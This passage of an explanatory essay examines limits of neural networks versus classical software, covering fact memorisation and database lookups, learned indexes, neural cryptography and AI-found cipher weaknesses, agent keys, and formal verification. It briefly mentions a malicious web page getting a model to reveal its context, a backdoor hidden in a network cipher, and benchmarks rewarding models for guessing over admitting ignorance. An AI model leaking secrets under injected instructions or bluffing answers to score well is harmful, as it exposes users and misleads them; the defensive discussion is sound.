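Better training may not raise the limit much. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on about 1,300 factual questions, many of them very obscure. Across 93 models with public weights, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Newer models did not do significantly better than older ones of the same size, although their reasoning had improved quickly. Li argues that a network can compress a method for solving problems but can't work out an arbitrary fact from other facts. For example, storing the year a university was founded takes about 9 bits if there are 500 possible years.

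Li also found that a model's total parameter count predicts its knowledge better than the number of parameters it uses per token. A network could therefore store more facts without a proportional increase in computation per token.

### Learning to look things up

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, proved a simple lower limit on the size of a network that memorises a table. If it has P parameters of b bits each, there are at most 2ᵇᴾ possible settings of its weights. Suppose the table lists N people, and attribute a (such as birthplace) has Vₐ possible values. Every possible table needs its own setting, so

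P ≥ (N / b) × the sum of log₂ Vₐ over all attributes

Each person in the test data had one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, which comes to about 31 bits per person. Storing these facts for a million people would take about 16 million parameters if each parameter stores 2 bits.

The limit doesn't apply to a model that can query a database. Houliston and colleagues described an eight-layer transformer that identifies the attribute in a question, copies the person's name into a query for that attribute, and copies the returned value into its answer. The transformer's size depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of people. This result concerns storage, whereas Lin and Xu's theorem about tools concerned the length of a calculation. The facts still take up space in the database, but disk space is cheap, and the database reads only the records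 it needs.

Houliston and colleagues trained small transformers to find the smallest that could recall at least 95% of a set of facts. Without a database, each additional fact required about eight more parameters, or roughly one bit per parameter. With a database, the required size stopped growing at around 1,000 facts. Models trained on fewer facts tended to memorise them, even though they could send queries, and then failed on new databases. Models trained on more facts learned the general form of a query and could use new databases.

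The same researchers then gave existing models of up to eight billion parameters up to 50,000 new facts. Memorising the facts lowered the models' scores on a test of general language ability, especially in small models. Learning to query a database instead took fewer than 20 training steps and left the scores almost unchanged. But models that had memorised the facts could answer more quickly, because they didn't have to write a query.

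Fine-tuning may not always do this much damage. *From Style to Facts*, a large study of Google's Gemini 1.5, rejects the common view that fine-tuning works for new styles and tasks but not for new facts, and attributes the mixed results to specific factors. Even so, 95% recall is low for a database, since a bank with a million accounts would have 50,000 wrong balances.

### Recall with and without the database

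In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) trained models to use a database from the start. They extracted 54.6 million facts from Wikipedia and inserted lookups into the training text. They also left the looked-up values out of the training objective, so training did less to make the models memorise them.

A model of this kind with 382 million parameters answered 50.8% of questions about obscure subjects correctly. An ordinary model of the same size got 22.7%, and Meta's Llama 2, with seven billion parameters, got 29.2%. In biographies written by the database-trained model, 31.9% of the statements were accurate, but only 12.8% were after the researchers disconnected its database. Even 31.9% is poor, and the database itself contained some errors. Its software also matched names by similarity, so a lookup could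 return the wrong person's details.

*Externalise the Memory* (2026) found a larger gain in an embodied agent, one that acts through a real or simulated body. With the same weights, the agent succeeded in 15 of 100 trials without access to its recorded experience and 49 of 100 with access. Training the experience into the weights barely helped.

### Changing and deleting a fact

Engineers can edit weights directly without retraining the whole network. Some layers of a transformer behave partly like a table, in which a list of numbers k represents a subject and the weights W turn it into another list, Wk, that carries a fact about that subject. The simplest way to replace that fact with a new one, v, is

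W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. But for another subject, represented by j, the output changes by

(v − Wk) × (kᵀj) / (kᵀk)

This is zero only if j is at right angles to k. Lists of 4,096 numbers allow at most 4,096 directions that are all at right angles to one another. A large model stores millions of facts, so editing one usually disturbs others. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a refined version of the edit, which limits the disturbance, to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model may still recommend a Paris hotel with a view of the tower, because the edit doesn't update everything that follows from the location.

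Teaching models to use tools makes them easier to update, but it doesn't prevent forgetting. *Towards Practical Tool Usage for Continually Learning LLMs* (2024) compared models with and without tools as they learned several tasks one after another. Those with tools learned new tasks more accurately, but could forget more of the earlier ones. When training included examples from earlier tasks, they learned to use the tools almost perfectly.

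Deleting facts from weights is called unlearning. A standard test, TOFU, uses 200 fictional authors with 20 questions about each. A model passes if, after unlearning, it is statistically indistinguishable from one that never trained on the deleted authors. Zhao and colleagues removed those authors' entries from their model's database. The model passed with no loss of general ability, whereas a leading method that retrains the weights reduced general ability.

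However, removing an entry deletes only the copy in the database. The model from Zhao and colleagues still completed 38.5% of factual statements correctly on another test with its database disconnected, compared with 58.1% when connected. It may have guessed some of these, but they acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights. A company with a legal duty to erase someone's data would have to check both the database and the weights.

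### Why models state false facts

If a record doesn't exist, a database returns an error, while a language model may invent an answer. Adam Kalai of OpenAI and colleagues offered an explanation in 2025. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by memorising them, which is hard if a fact appears only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, their analysis predicts that a model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training.

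Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, more than admitting ignorance would. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for errors. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

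They also point out that a system that never invents facts is easy to build. It could look up answers in a database of questions, use a calculator for arithmetic, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would be reliable but unable to answer most of what people ask.

### When memory and tool disagree

A model can also retrieve the right value and then ignore it. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2025) tested seven models on the same questions twice, once using only memory and once using only tools. Most of the questions came from mathematics, science and general knowledge tests. The two answers differed 14.1% of the time for GPT-4o and 83.2% for the worst model, which had eight billion parameters.

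The researchers then asked each model to choose between its answer from memory and the tool's answer. GPT-4o kept its own answer in 41.9% of cases where only the tool was right and followed the tool in 41.7% of cases where only its memory was right, which is little better than chance. Warning the models about possible misinformation hardly reduced the conflicts, while supplying additional documents helped somewhat more.

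Always trusting the tool is not safe either. For QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, memory alone was right on 33.4% of all questions and the tool alone on 5.6%, perhaps because the model used its tools badly. All seven models are from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones have had far more training with tools. A simpler solution for a bank balance is Meijer's design, in which ordinary software puts the stored value into the answer and the model never handles it.

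### Predicting where a record is

Machine learning has been more successful inside the database, where it helps to find records that ordinary software stores. Databases find records with an index. A common kind, the B-tree, narrows the search one page at a time. If each page has 100 entries, the first page narrows 100 million records to a million, the next to 10,000, and so on.

In *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2017) observed that an index is already a kind of model, since it takes a key, such as an account number, and predicts where the record is. If a million records have the consecutive keys 1,000,000 to 1,999,999, subtracting 999,999 from a key gives the record's exact position. Real keys have gaps and clusters, but a model can learn their distribution. It estimates F(key), the share of keys no larger than the one requested, and the predicted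 position among N records is F(key) × N.

The prediction is often slightly wrong, so a conventional search corrects it. Suppose the model predicts position 5,000 and its error is never more than 32 places. The record must then be in one of the 65 positions from 4,968 to 5,032. The software compares the requested key with the one in the middle, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. This takes at most seven comparisons, while the same search over 100 million records would take about 27.

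Engineers find the model's maximum error by running it on every stored key. The bound also works for keys that aren't in the table if a larger key never gets an earlier predicted position, because the prediction for a missing key then falls between those for its neighbours. Without that property, the search can keep widening until it finds the right place. In either case, a bad prediction slows the lookup but doesn't change the answer.

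Kraska and colleagues first tried a small neural network, which took at least 80,000 nanoseconds to predict a record's position among 200 million web server records, while a B-tree took about 300. Much of the delay came from software designed for large networks. They then arranged simpler models in stages, with each model choosing the next, and converted them into compact C++ code. This version was up to 70% faster than a B-tree and used about a tenth of the memory. They did not propose replacing traditional indexes entirely, and they tested only data that didn't change.

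### A worst-case bound

*The PGM-index* (2019) describes a learned index with a speed guarantee. The engineer chooses a maximum error, say 32 places, and an algorithm fits the sorted keys with the fewest straight lines that predict each key's position within that error. It then makes a shorter list from the first key of each line and repeats the process until one line is enough. A lookup starts from that last line and works back down, correcting the prediction at each level with a short search.

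Each line, except perhaps the last in a list, covers at least 64 keys, because even a flat line through the middle of 64 consecutive positions is never more than 32 places off. So 100 million keys need at most about 1.6 million lines, and the levels above it need at most about 24,000, 382, six and one. A lookup's five short searches could take about 35 comparisons, more than the 27 of an ordinary search. But each short search stays within a small block of memory, and fetching distant blocks is often the slowest part of a lookup. Lines usually cover far more than 64 keys, so there are fewer levels.

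Liu (2024), in *Why Are Learned Indexes So Effective but Sometimes Ineffective?*, proved that with high probability, the lookup time of a PGM-index, a type of learned index, grows only as log log N, where N is the number of records. Squaring the number of records adds one to log log N (with base-2 logarithms). Liu also found that PGM-indexes are often slower in practice than this result suggests, and sped them up by a factor of up to 2.31 by combining different search methods.

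The PGM-index contains no neural network. *Querying in Constant Expected Time with Learned Indexes* (2024) reports that most learned indexes use simple models, such as straight lines, because they are quick to compute. The success of learned indexes is good evidence for learning from data, but weaker evidence for replacing software with neural networks.

### Inserts and production use

In *Benchmarking Learned Indexes*, by Ryan Marcus, Andreas Kipf and colleagues (2020), learned indexes outperformed well-tuned traditional ones on four real datasets that stayed in memory and didn't change. Inserting a record is harder because it shifts every later record by one place, which can push the index's predicted positions outside their error bound.

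*Dynamic Indexing Through Learned Indices with Worst-case Guarantees* (2025) describes a learned index that allows updates and keeps a worst-case bound. The index used about 7 to 8.5 times as much memory as an earlier updatable PGM-index and was slower on random updates, but it was about ten times as fast on updates chosen to be difficult. *Synchronized Rebuilds* (2026) examines the additional overhead when several users insert records at once.

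Published accounts of production use are scarce. In 2020, a team including Kraska and Beutel built a learned index into Bigtable, Google's large-scale database, and reported faster reads.

### Choosing how to answer a query

Databases also have to choose how to carry out each request. Suppose a shop wants all the orders from its 300 customers in Iceland. The database could find those customers first and then look up their orders, or it could read all ten million orders and check where each customer lives. Both plans give the same answer, but the first is probably much faster. A component called the query optimiser estimates how much work each plan would take and chooses one, and poor estimates can make a query take hours instead of seconds.

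Bao, a 2020 system by Ryan Marcus, Kraska and others, uses a neural network to improve these choices. For each query, it has the existing optimiser produce several plans under different restrictions, such as a ban on one method of combining tables. The network predicts how long each plan will take, and Bao learns from the actual running times. Microsoft later used a related approach in production for its large data-processing jobs.

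Bao can still choose a slow plan, particularly while it is learning or after the data changes. But as with MLGO in a compiler, a mistake doesn't change the query's result, because the conventional optimiser generates every plan.

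## Why cryptography is the hardest case for replacement

A learned index can afford to point to the wrong record, because a short search nearby finds the right one. Cryptography has no use for a near miss. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key so that only someone who holds the key can read it. The short output of a hash function works as a fingerprint of a file. SHA-224, a close relative of SHA-256, gives these results for two sentences that differ by one full stop:

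| Input | SHA-224 hash, in hexadecimal |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | 730e109b d7a8a32b 1cb9d9a0 9aa2325d 2430587d dbc0c38b ad911525 |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog. | 619cba8e 8e05826e 9b8c519c 0a5c68f4 fb653e8a 3d8aa04b b2c8cd4c |

Each hash has 224 bits, and these two differ in 111 of them, about as many as two random strings would.

The scrambling comes from simple steps repeated many times. SHA-256 keeps eight 32-bit numbers. In each of 64 rounds, it rotates the bits of some of them, combines the numbers by fixed rules, and adds a constant and a piece of the message. One wrong bit in an early round changes several bits in the next, and by the last round about half the output bits are wrong. In long addition, a wrong digit usually leaves most of the others correct.

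Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of success. If a network got each bit of a 256-bit hash right 99% of the time, independently, it would get the whole hash right only about 8% of the time, and its other answers would be worthless.

Two devices exchanging encrypted messages also have to compute exactly the same function, often on different hardware. Few readers mind when rounding differences change a chatbot's wording, but if the keys computed by a bank's server and a customer's phone differed by one bit, neither device could decrypt the other's messages. And an attacker can choose the inputs, so a flaw that random tests would almost never find can still break the system's security.

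### Why learning a cipher would break it

In his 1991 survey *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, Rivest called codebreaking and machine learning "sister fields". A codebreaker usually knows the system but not the key. Each possible key gives a different function, and the codebreaker has to work out from examples of inputs and outputs which one is in use. Training a model is much the same, because it also means finding a function from examples.

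Cryptographers want a cipher to behave like a pseudorandom function. Anyone with the key can compute such a function quickly, but no one without the key can efficiently tell it from a truly random function, even after seeing the outputs for inputs they chose.

Suppose a network trains on examples from a cipher and then predicts the first bit of the output for new inputs, with probability ½ + δ of being right. With a truly random function, earlier examples would reveal nothing about the output for a new input, so the probability would be exactly ½. The network's accuracy can therefore be used to distinguish the cipher from a random function, which means that a network with even a small advantage would have broken the cipher. If δ is 0.01, for example, the network should get about 20,400 of 40,000 predictions right instead of 20,000, a gap of four standard deviations.

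The argument relies on pseudorandom functions, which exist if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) do, but nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Nobody has proved that AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, behaves like a pseudorandom function either. The evidence is that 25 years of attempts to break it have failed. The argument also assumes that the learner doesn't have the key. SHA-256 has no key and its definition is public, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it, although a network that sees only inputs and hashes would probably fail in the same way. The theorem also doesn't rule out learning from recordings of every step of a computation, which is how Papazov and colleagues' networks learned exact procedures.

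Rivest also describes a result by Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant about much simpler functions, including threshold circuits of fixed depth, which are in effect neural networks with a few layers. If RSA, a common encryption method, is hard to break, then no efficient method can learn all such circuits from examples, even well enough to predict noticeably better than chance. Under that assumption, a small network can compute functions that no training procedure could efficiently find from examples alone.

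*Is ML-Based Cryptanalysis Inherently Limited?*, by Shafran, Malach and colleagues, proves that ordinary neural network training can in principle imitate any attack that examines examples one by one, even though the training averages over many examples. Cipher designers therefore can't dismiss networks as inherently weak attackers.

### Carrying out a cipher inside a network

A network can still run a cipher if someone puts the steps into its weights. Ciphers make heavy use of exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. Units that replace negative numbers with zero can compute it:

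a XOR b = a + b − 2 × max(0, a + b − 1)

This is correct for all four pairs of bits. But a network accepts any number, including fractions that a processor would never receive as a bit. If a is 0.5 and b is 0, for example, the result is 0.5. In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) showed that natural network versions of standard ciphers are insecure against an attacker who can submit such inputs. Their attack on a network version of AES succeeded every time, though it did not break AES itself. They also designed a protected version, which adds a fixed number of layers, and proved it secure.

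That extra work only restores the security an ordinary AES program already had. There may be other reasons to do it, such as letting a network decrypt its own input or check that a request is authorised. (It could also hide a backdoor.)

A language model could write out the steps instead. Hashing a short message with SHA-256 takes about 2,300 operations on 32-bit numbers. At four tokens per result, the model would write about 9,200 tokens, which would cost 37 cents and take a minute and a half at Fable 5.2's price and speed. An ordinary processor core computes the same hash in roughly half a microsecond. Even if the model got each operation right 99.99% of the time, about one hash in five would be wrong.

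### Networks that devised their own encryption

Some researchers have tried to get new cryptography out of networks instead of making networks run the old kind. In 2002, Ido Kanter, Wolfgang Kinzel and Eran Kanter proposed a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. Each person has a small network with whole-number weights, randomly chosen and kept secret. At each step, both networks receive the same public random input. Each of three units computes the sign of its weighted sum, σ, which is +1 or −1, and the network outputs the product

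τ = σ₁ × σ₂ × σ₃

The two people tell each other their value of τ. If the values match, each network adjusts the weights of the units that agreed with τ. After a few hundred steps, the two sets of weights are usually identical and can serve as the key. An eavesdropper can train a third network on the same messages, but that network tends to learn the weights more slowly because it can't influence the other two.

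Alexander Klimov, Anton Mityagin and Adi Shamir broke the scheme the same year, in three different ways. Allowing a wider range of weights made those attacks less successful, but in 2004 a group that included Ido Kanter and Kinzel found an attack that stayed just as successful as the range grew. Work on variants has continued, and *Crypto Makes AI Evolve* (2022) lists one meant for "real-life systems", but no major internet standard uses any of them. Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, later worked with Gerault and Hambitzer on neural network versions of AES.

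In *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography* (2016), Martín Abadi and David Andersen of Google trained three networks together. The first encrypted short messages with a shared key, the second decrypted them with the key, and the third tried to read them without it. Training rewarded the first two when the second recovered the message and the third got about half the bits wrong. The target was half because if the third got every bit wrong, flipping them all would reveal the message.

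In successful runs, the first two networks found a form of encryption that nobody had taught them. But the test was only against another small network, and Abadi and Andersen wrote that neural networks "are generally not meant to be great at cryptography". In 2018, Murilo Coutinho and colleagues found that this kind of training was likely to produce insecure encryption unless the eavesdropper was stronger. With a stronger one, their networks learned the one-time pad, a method more than a century old. It XORs each bit of the message with a fresh random bit of key, and is unbreakable when used properly.

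### AI as a codebreaker

Networks have been far more successful at finding weaknesses in existing algorithms. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard. A signature lets anyone with a public key check that the holder of the matching private key approved a message. HAWK was meant to be post-quantum (able to resist the large quantum computers that would break RSA), and it had survived two years of expert review. The model Claude Mythos Preview, guided by one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours with about $100,000 of computing.

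For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended. Nobody had deployed HAWK. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to the site PostQuantum.com.

Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a weakened AES with seven rounds instead of ten. It developed the attack in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains why this attack is harder to check than the one on HAWK. Anyone can run the HAWK attack and see whether it recovers a key. The AES attack is far too slow to run, so checking it requires a proof, and experts still have to make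 sure that the proof is of the right statement.

In November, Anthropic released results on lattice problems, which underlie several of the new post-quantum standards. A panel of cryptographers assessed them in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main result is a quantum algorithm whose running time grows much more slowly than expected as certain lattices get larger. It is impractical against the current standards because it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest keys. Other results in the release strengthen the case for using lattices with less structure. The panel expects the attack to improve, but it advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum methods.

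A separate set of discoveries has caused more alarm. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that US agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, but not "an immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and are not publishing their methods. They said the flaws are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and do not affect the US post-quantum standards.

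Both companies will move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The US standards agency NIST (2026) also called for more speed and said it remains confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's assurance seems to concern only the published lattice results. The public has only the two companies' word for the undisclosed flaws.

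Research on AI code-breaking may now slow down. A Reuters report cited unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work at the request of the National Security Agency (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, The Jerusalem Post). By 8 December the agency was denying that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

Encryption remains classical software despite these discoveries. The post-quantum standards are published procedures that ordinary processors carry out with whole-number arithmetic. But the discoveries do expose a limit of classical software. A programmer can prove that a program computes a cipher correctly, but the cipher's security usually depends on the belief that nobody can solve some mathematical problem quickly, and AI has made such beliefs less safe. Engineers can respond by swapping one algorithm for another,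 as long as the cipher is a separate component with an exact definition. A cipher stored in a network's weights would be harder to replace. CIRG recommends designing systems so that algorithms can be swapped quickly.

### Keys and signatures for AI agents

As AI agents do more, they need more classical cryptography. An agent that buys train tickets has to show the railway that it acts for a particular customer, and the railway can't simply take the agent's word for it. The agent usually presents an access token, which is a secret string that the railway's software links to one account, a list of permitted actions and an expiry date. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, adds a signed document that records what the customer has authorised. A shop can check the signature without trusting the model.

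The private key belongs in ordinary software outside the model. A malicious web page might get a model to reveal anything in its context, but the model can't reveal a key it has never received. When an agent buys a train ticket, the software can also refuse to sign a purchase above the customer's limit, though it can't check whether the agent picked the right train.

### Proving which model gave an answer

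A customer who pays for a large model can't easily tell whether the provider has substituted a cheaper one. Cryptography lets the provider prove which model it used. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then attaches a proof to each answer showing that those weights produced it.

Such proofs are practical to check because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two large matrices, A and B, gives C. Instead of repeating the multiplication, a checker picks a random list of numbers r and tests whether

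A(Br) = Cr

To check that a matrix C is the product of A and B, a verifier can pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 1,400 times fewer operations than multiplying A and B again. If C is wrong anywhere and the numbers in r come from a large enough set, the two results almost always differ. Proofs about whole networks use more elaborate versions of this check, which also keep the weights secret.

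Producing the proof is the slow part. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-weight model. By a rough estimate, that is several thousand times longer than the pass itself takes on the same kind of chip. The proof was under 200 kilobytes. In 2025, zkGPT proved a pass through GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. These systems work in whole numbers, so the provider must first convert the network from floating point, and the proof covers only the converted version.

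Secure hardware adds much less overhead. The chip signs a statement about which software and weights it has loaded. In 2024 tests, the protected mode on Nvidia's H100 slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7%. The customer has to trust the manufacturer and hope that nobody has extracted the chip's signing key.

Either method identifies the model, but neither checks its answer. If the model adds up a receipt wrongly, the proof will still be valid.

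## What can be proved about a program and about a network

Guaranteeing that an answer is right, and not just that a particular model gave it, requires formal verification, which is a proof that the system meets its specification on every allowed input. Such proofs are laborious but practical for programs with exact tasks. Networks are harder to verify, partly because of how they compute and partly because of the tasks people give them.

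### A proof about three lines of code

The receipt program starts with a total of zero and adds each price in turn. Its specification is that the final total equals the sum of all the prices. The proof uses an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the loop:

after i passes, total = the sum of the first i prices

Before the first pass, the total is zero, which is the sum of no prices. If the total after i passes is the sum of the first i prices, the next pass adds the next price, so the total after i + 1 passes is the sum of the first i + 1 prices. A list of n prices takes n passes, so the program ends with the sum of all n.

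The proof assumes that the total can grow without limit, whereas a 32-bit signed variable stops at 2,147,483,647. Jon Bentley made the same assumption in his 1986 book *Programming Pearls* when he proved correct a version of binary search that finds the middle of a range by computing (low + high) / 2. Twenty years later, Joshua Bloch reported that the same line in Java's standard library failed on arrays of around a billion entries, because low + high overflowed. A proof tool that models 32-bit numbers would have rejected Bentley's proof until someone ruled out the overflow.

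### The seL4 kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system with full control of the hardware. seL4 is an unusually small kernel of about 10,000 lines of code. It isolates programs from one another and controls which of them can communicate. It runs in some NIO electric cars and in military drones. In 2009, researchers in Sydney completed a proof that its C code meets its specification.

The proof works through several levels of detail. For example, the most abstract specification lets the scheduler, which chooses what runs next, pick any ready task or leave the processor idle. A more detailed specification says that the tasks with the highest priority take turns. The C code implements that rule with lists and pointers. The researchers proved that the abstract specification permits every step of the detailed one, and then that the detailed specification permits every step of the C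 code.

*seL4* (Heiser, 2026) describes later proofs about the machine code and the specification. A translation validator checks that the machine code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Other proofs show that, under the specification, programs cannot read or change each other's data without permission.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The main assumptions are:

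- The hardware works as its documentation describes.
- About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- Devices that write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel.

The confidentiality proof also does not cover timing, so a secret might still leak to a program through how long an operation takes. The proofs so far apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core.

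The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code in more than 15 years. In that time it has found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code. The proof work uncovered 160 bugs in the C code. Testing, early use and other analysis had found only 16 of them.

All this was expensive. The proof took 11 person-years for 8,500 lines of C, plus about nine more for reusable tools and libraries. It ran to 200,000 lines, and has since grown to over a million. At 11 person-years per 8,500 lines, Bun's 535,496 lines would take nearly 700 person-years. Even that is probably too low, because Heiser reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's length. Dividing a system into k equal, independent modules would in theory cut the work to 1/k, since

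k × (S/k)² = S²/k

where S is the length of the whole specification. Real modules depend on each other, and Heiser says that seL4's functions are too interdependent to gain much from this.

The cost looks less extreme compared with conventional methods. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, cites an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for high-level security certification. At that rate, certifying seL4 would cost about $8.7 million and provide weaker assurance.

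### The specification gap

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on Heiser's blog, illustrates this with a function that sorts a list of numbers. Suppose the specification requires the output to be the same length as the input and in increasing order. A function that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on meets both conditions. Requiring every number in the output to come from the input rules out that function, but another could still turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. The specification also has to require that each number occurs equally often in both lists.

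A kernel is much harder to specify than sorting, which can itself take more than two attempts. The specification of the seL4 kernel has 4,900 lines, more than half as many as its C code. The first stage of the proof led to about 500 changes across the two levels of specification, and about half of them concerned bugs in the design or algorithms. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* warns that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

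The researchers narrowed the gap between the specification and what people expect from the system by proving security properties of the specification, and they still test verified code to see whether it behaves as its developers intended. But Heiser points out that no proof can close the gap completely, because those expectations start out as informal ideas.

### Bounding two neurons

A trained network is also a fixed calculation, so people can prove things about it too. Take two neurons that read the same input x, which lies between −1 and 1, and combine them as

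y = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x)

Turkcan's compiled computer uses this pair as a yes-or-no test. Suppose the specification is that y must never be negative.

The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the range of each neuron separately. The first neuron lies between 0 and 2, and the second between 0 and 1. So the method bounds y between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2, which isn't tight enough to prove the property. y actually always lies between 0 and 1. It could equal −1 only if x were −1 for the first neuron and 1 for the second. Interval bounds allow this because they don't take into account that both neurons have the same input x.

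The error grows with depth. If y becomes the input to an identical pair, the bounds widen to −2 and 3. After ten pairs they are −10 and 11, although the true output is exactly 1 from the second pair onwards. In large networks, where each neuron adds up hundreds of loose ranges, the bounds can soon become useless.

Splitting the input into two cases proves the property. When x is between −1 and 0, the second neuron is 0, so y is between 0 and 1. When x is between 0 and 1, the first neuron is at least 1 and the second is at most 1, so y is again at least 0. Keeping formulas instead of ranges gives a tighter result in the second case, because (x + 1) − x is exactly 1. The leading verifiers use both methods, bounding neurons with linear formulas and splitting into cases where the bounds are too loose.

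### Aircraft that turned a table into networks

Each neuron of this kind is either off, with an output of zero, or on, so a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published *Reluplex*, a method that avoids checking most of these cases separately. It searches for a counterexample by treating each neuron's input and output as unknowns in a set of linear equations. At first it ignores the rule that the output must equal max(0, input), and then it repairs violations one at a time. It splits a neuron into its two cases only if that neuron keeps needing repair. If every remaining case is impossible, no counterexample exists.

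Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. They did this by turning logic puzzles into networks. If 1 means true and 0 means false, the condition "a or b or c" becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

which is 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 if none is. Adding up these values for all the conditions in a puzzle gives the number that hold. The puzzle has a solution exactly when the sum can reach the total number of conditions. (A few extra neurons force the inputs to be 0 or 1.) So a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no method can. This is a statement about the worst case, however, and practical networks may be easier.

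Their main test was ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. An early design stored its advice in a lookup table of about two gigabytes, which was awkward for aircraft computers, so engineers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in less than three megabytes. Proofs were needed because the networks could depart from the table and also gave advice for situations between its entries. One property to prove is that the network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

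Testing four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each makes 186 checks. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In this year's verification competition, three tools completed all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per check. They proved that the property held in 139 checks and found counterexamples in the other 47.

### What verifiers can handle now

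Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools. These are some results for the winner, α,β-CROWN:

| Networks | Parameters | What each check required | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | sensible collision advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Database indexes and other computer systems | 33,000 to 37 million | bounded errors, or larger outputs for larger inputs | 194 | 0 | 0 |
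| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | the same label after small pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic sign readers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | the same label after small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | the same label after tiny pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Size is not the only difficulty, since the vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters as VGG16. Attention multiplies computed values, which is hard to bound with linear formulas. The organisers also left the easy cases out of the vision transformer test, whereas some of the VGG16 checks allowed only one pixel to change.

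A language model with a trillion parameters is about 7,000 times as large as VGG16. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that their verifiers don't yet scale to a whole language model, although the models they studied have at most about two billion parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyzed all of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. For 40% of samples, it certified that very small changes to the numbers representing the input would not change the model's next token. It doubled its error estimates to avoid false certificates, because smaller factors had let errors through in tests. Since the factor was chosen by testing, the result is weaker than a proof from first principles.

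Another approach is to bound how often a model misbehaves instead of proving that it never does. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier estimates of rare behaviour had no guarantee of accuracy, and proposes bounds that have one.

### Nobody can define a pedestrian

Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so faster verifiers alone couldn't prove that a network recognises pedestrians. Most image checks in the competition therefore require only that the network's answer stays the same when a particular photograph changes slightly. Such a proof covers an enormous number of nearly identical images, but it doesn't apply to other photographs.

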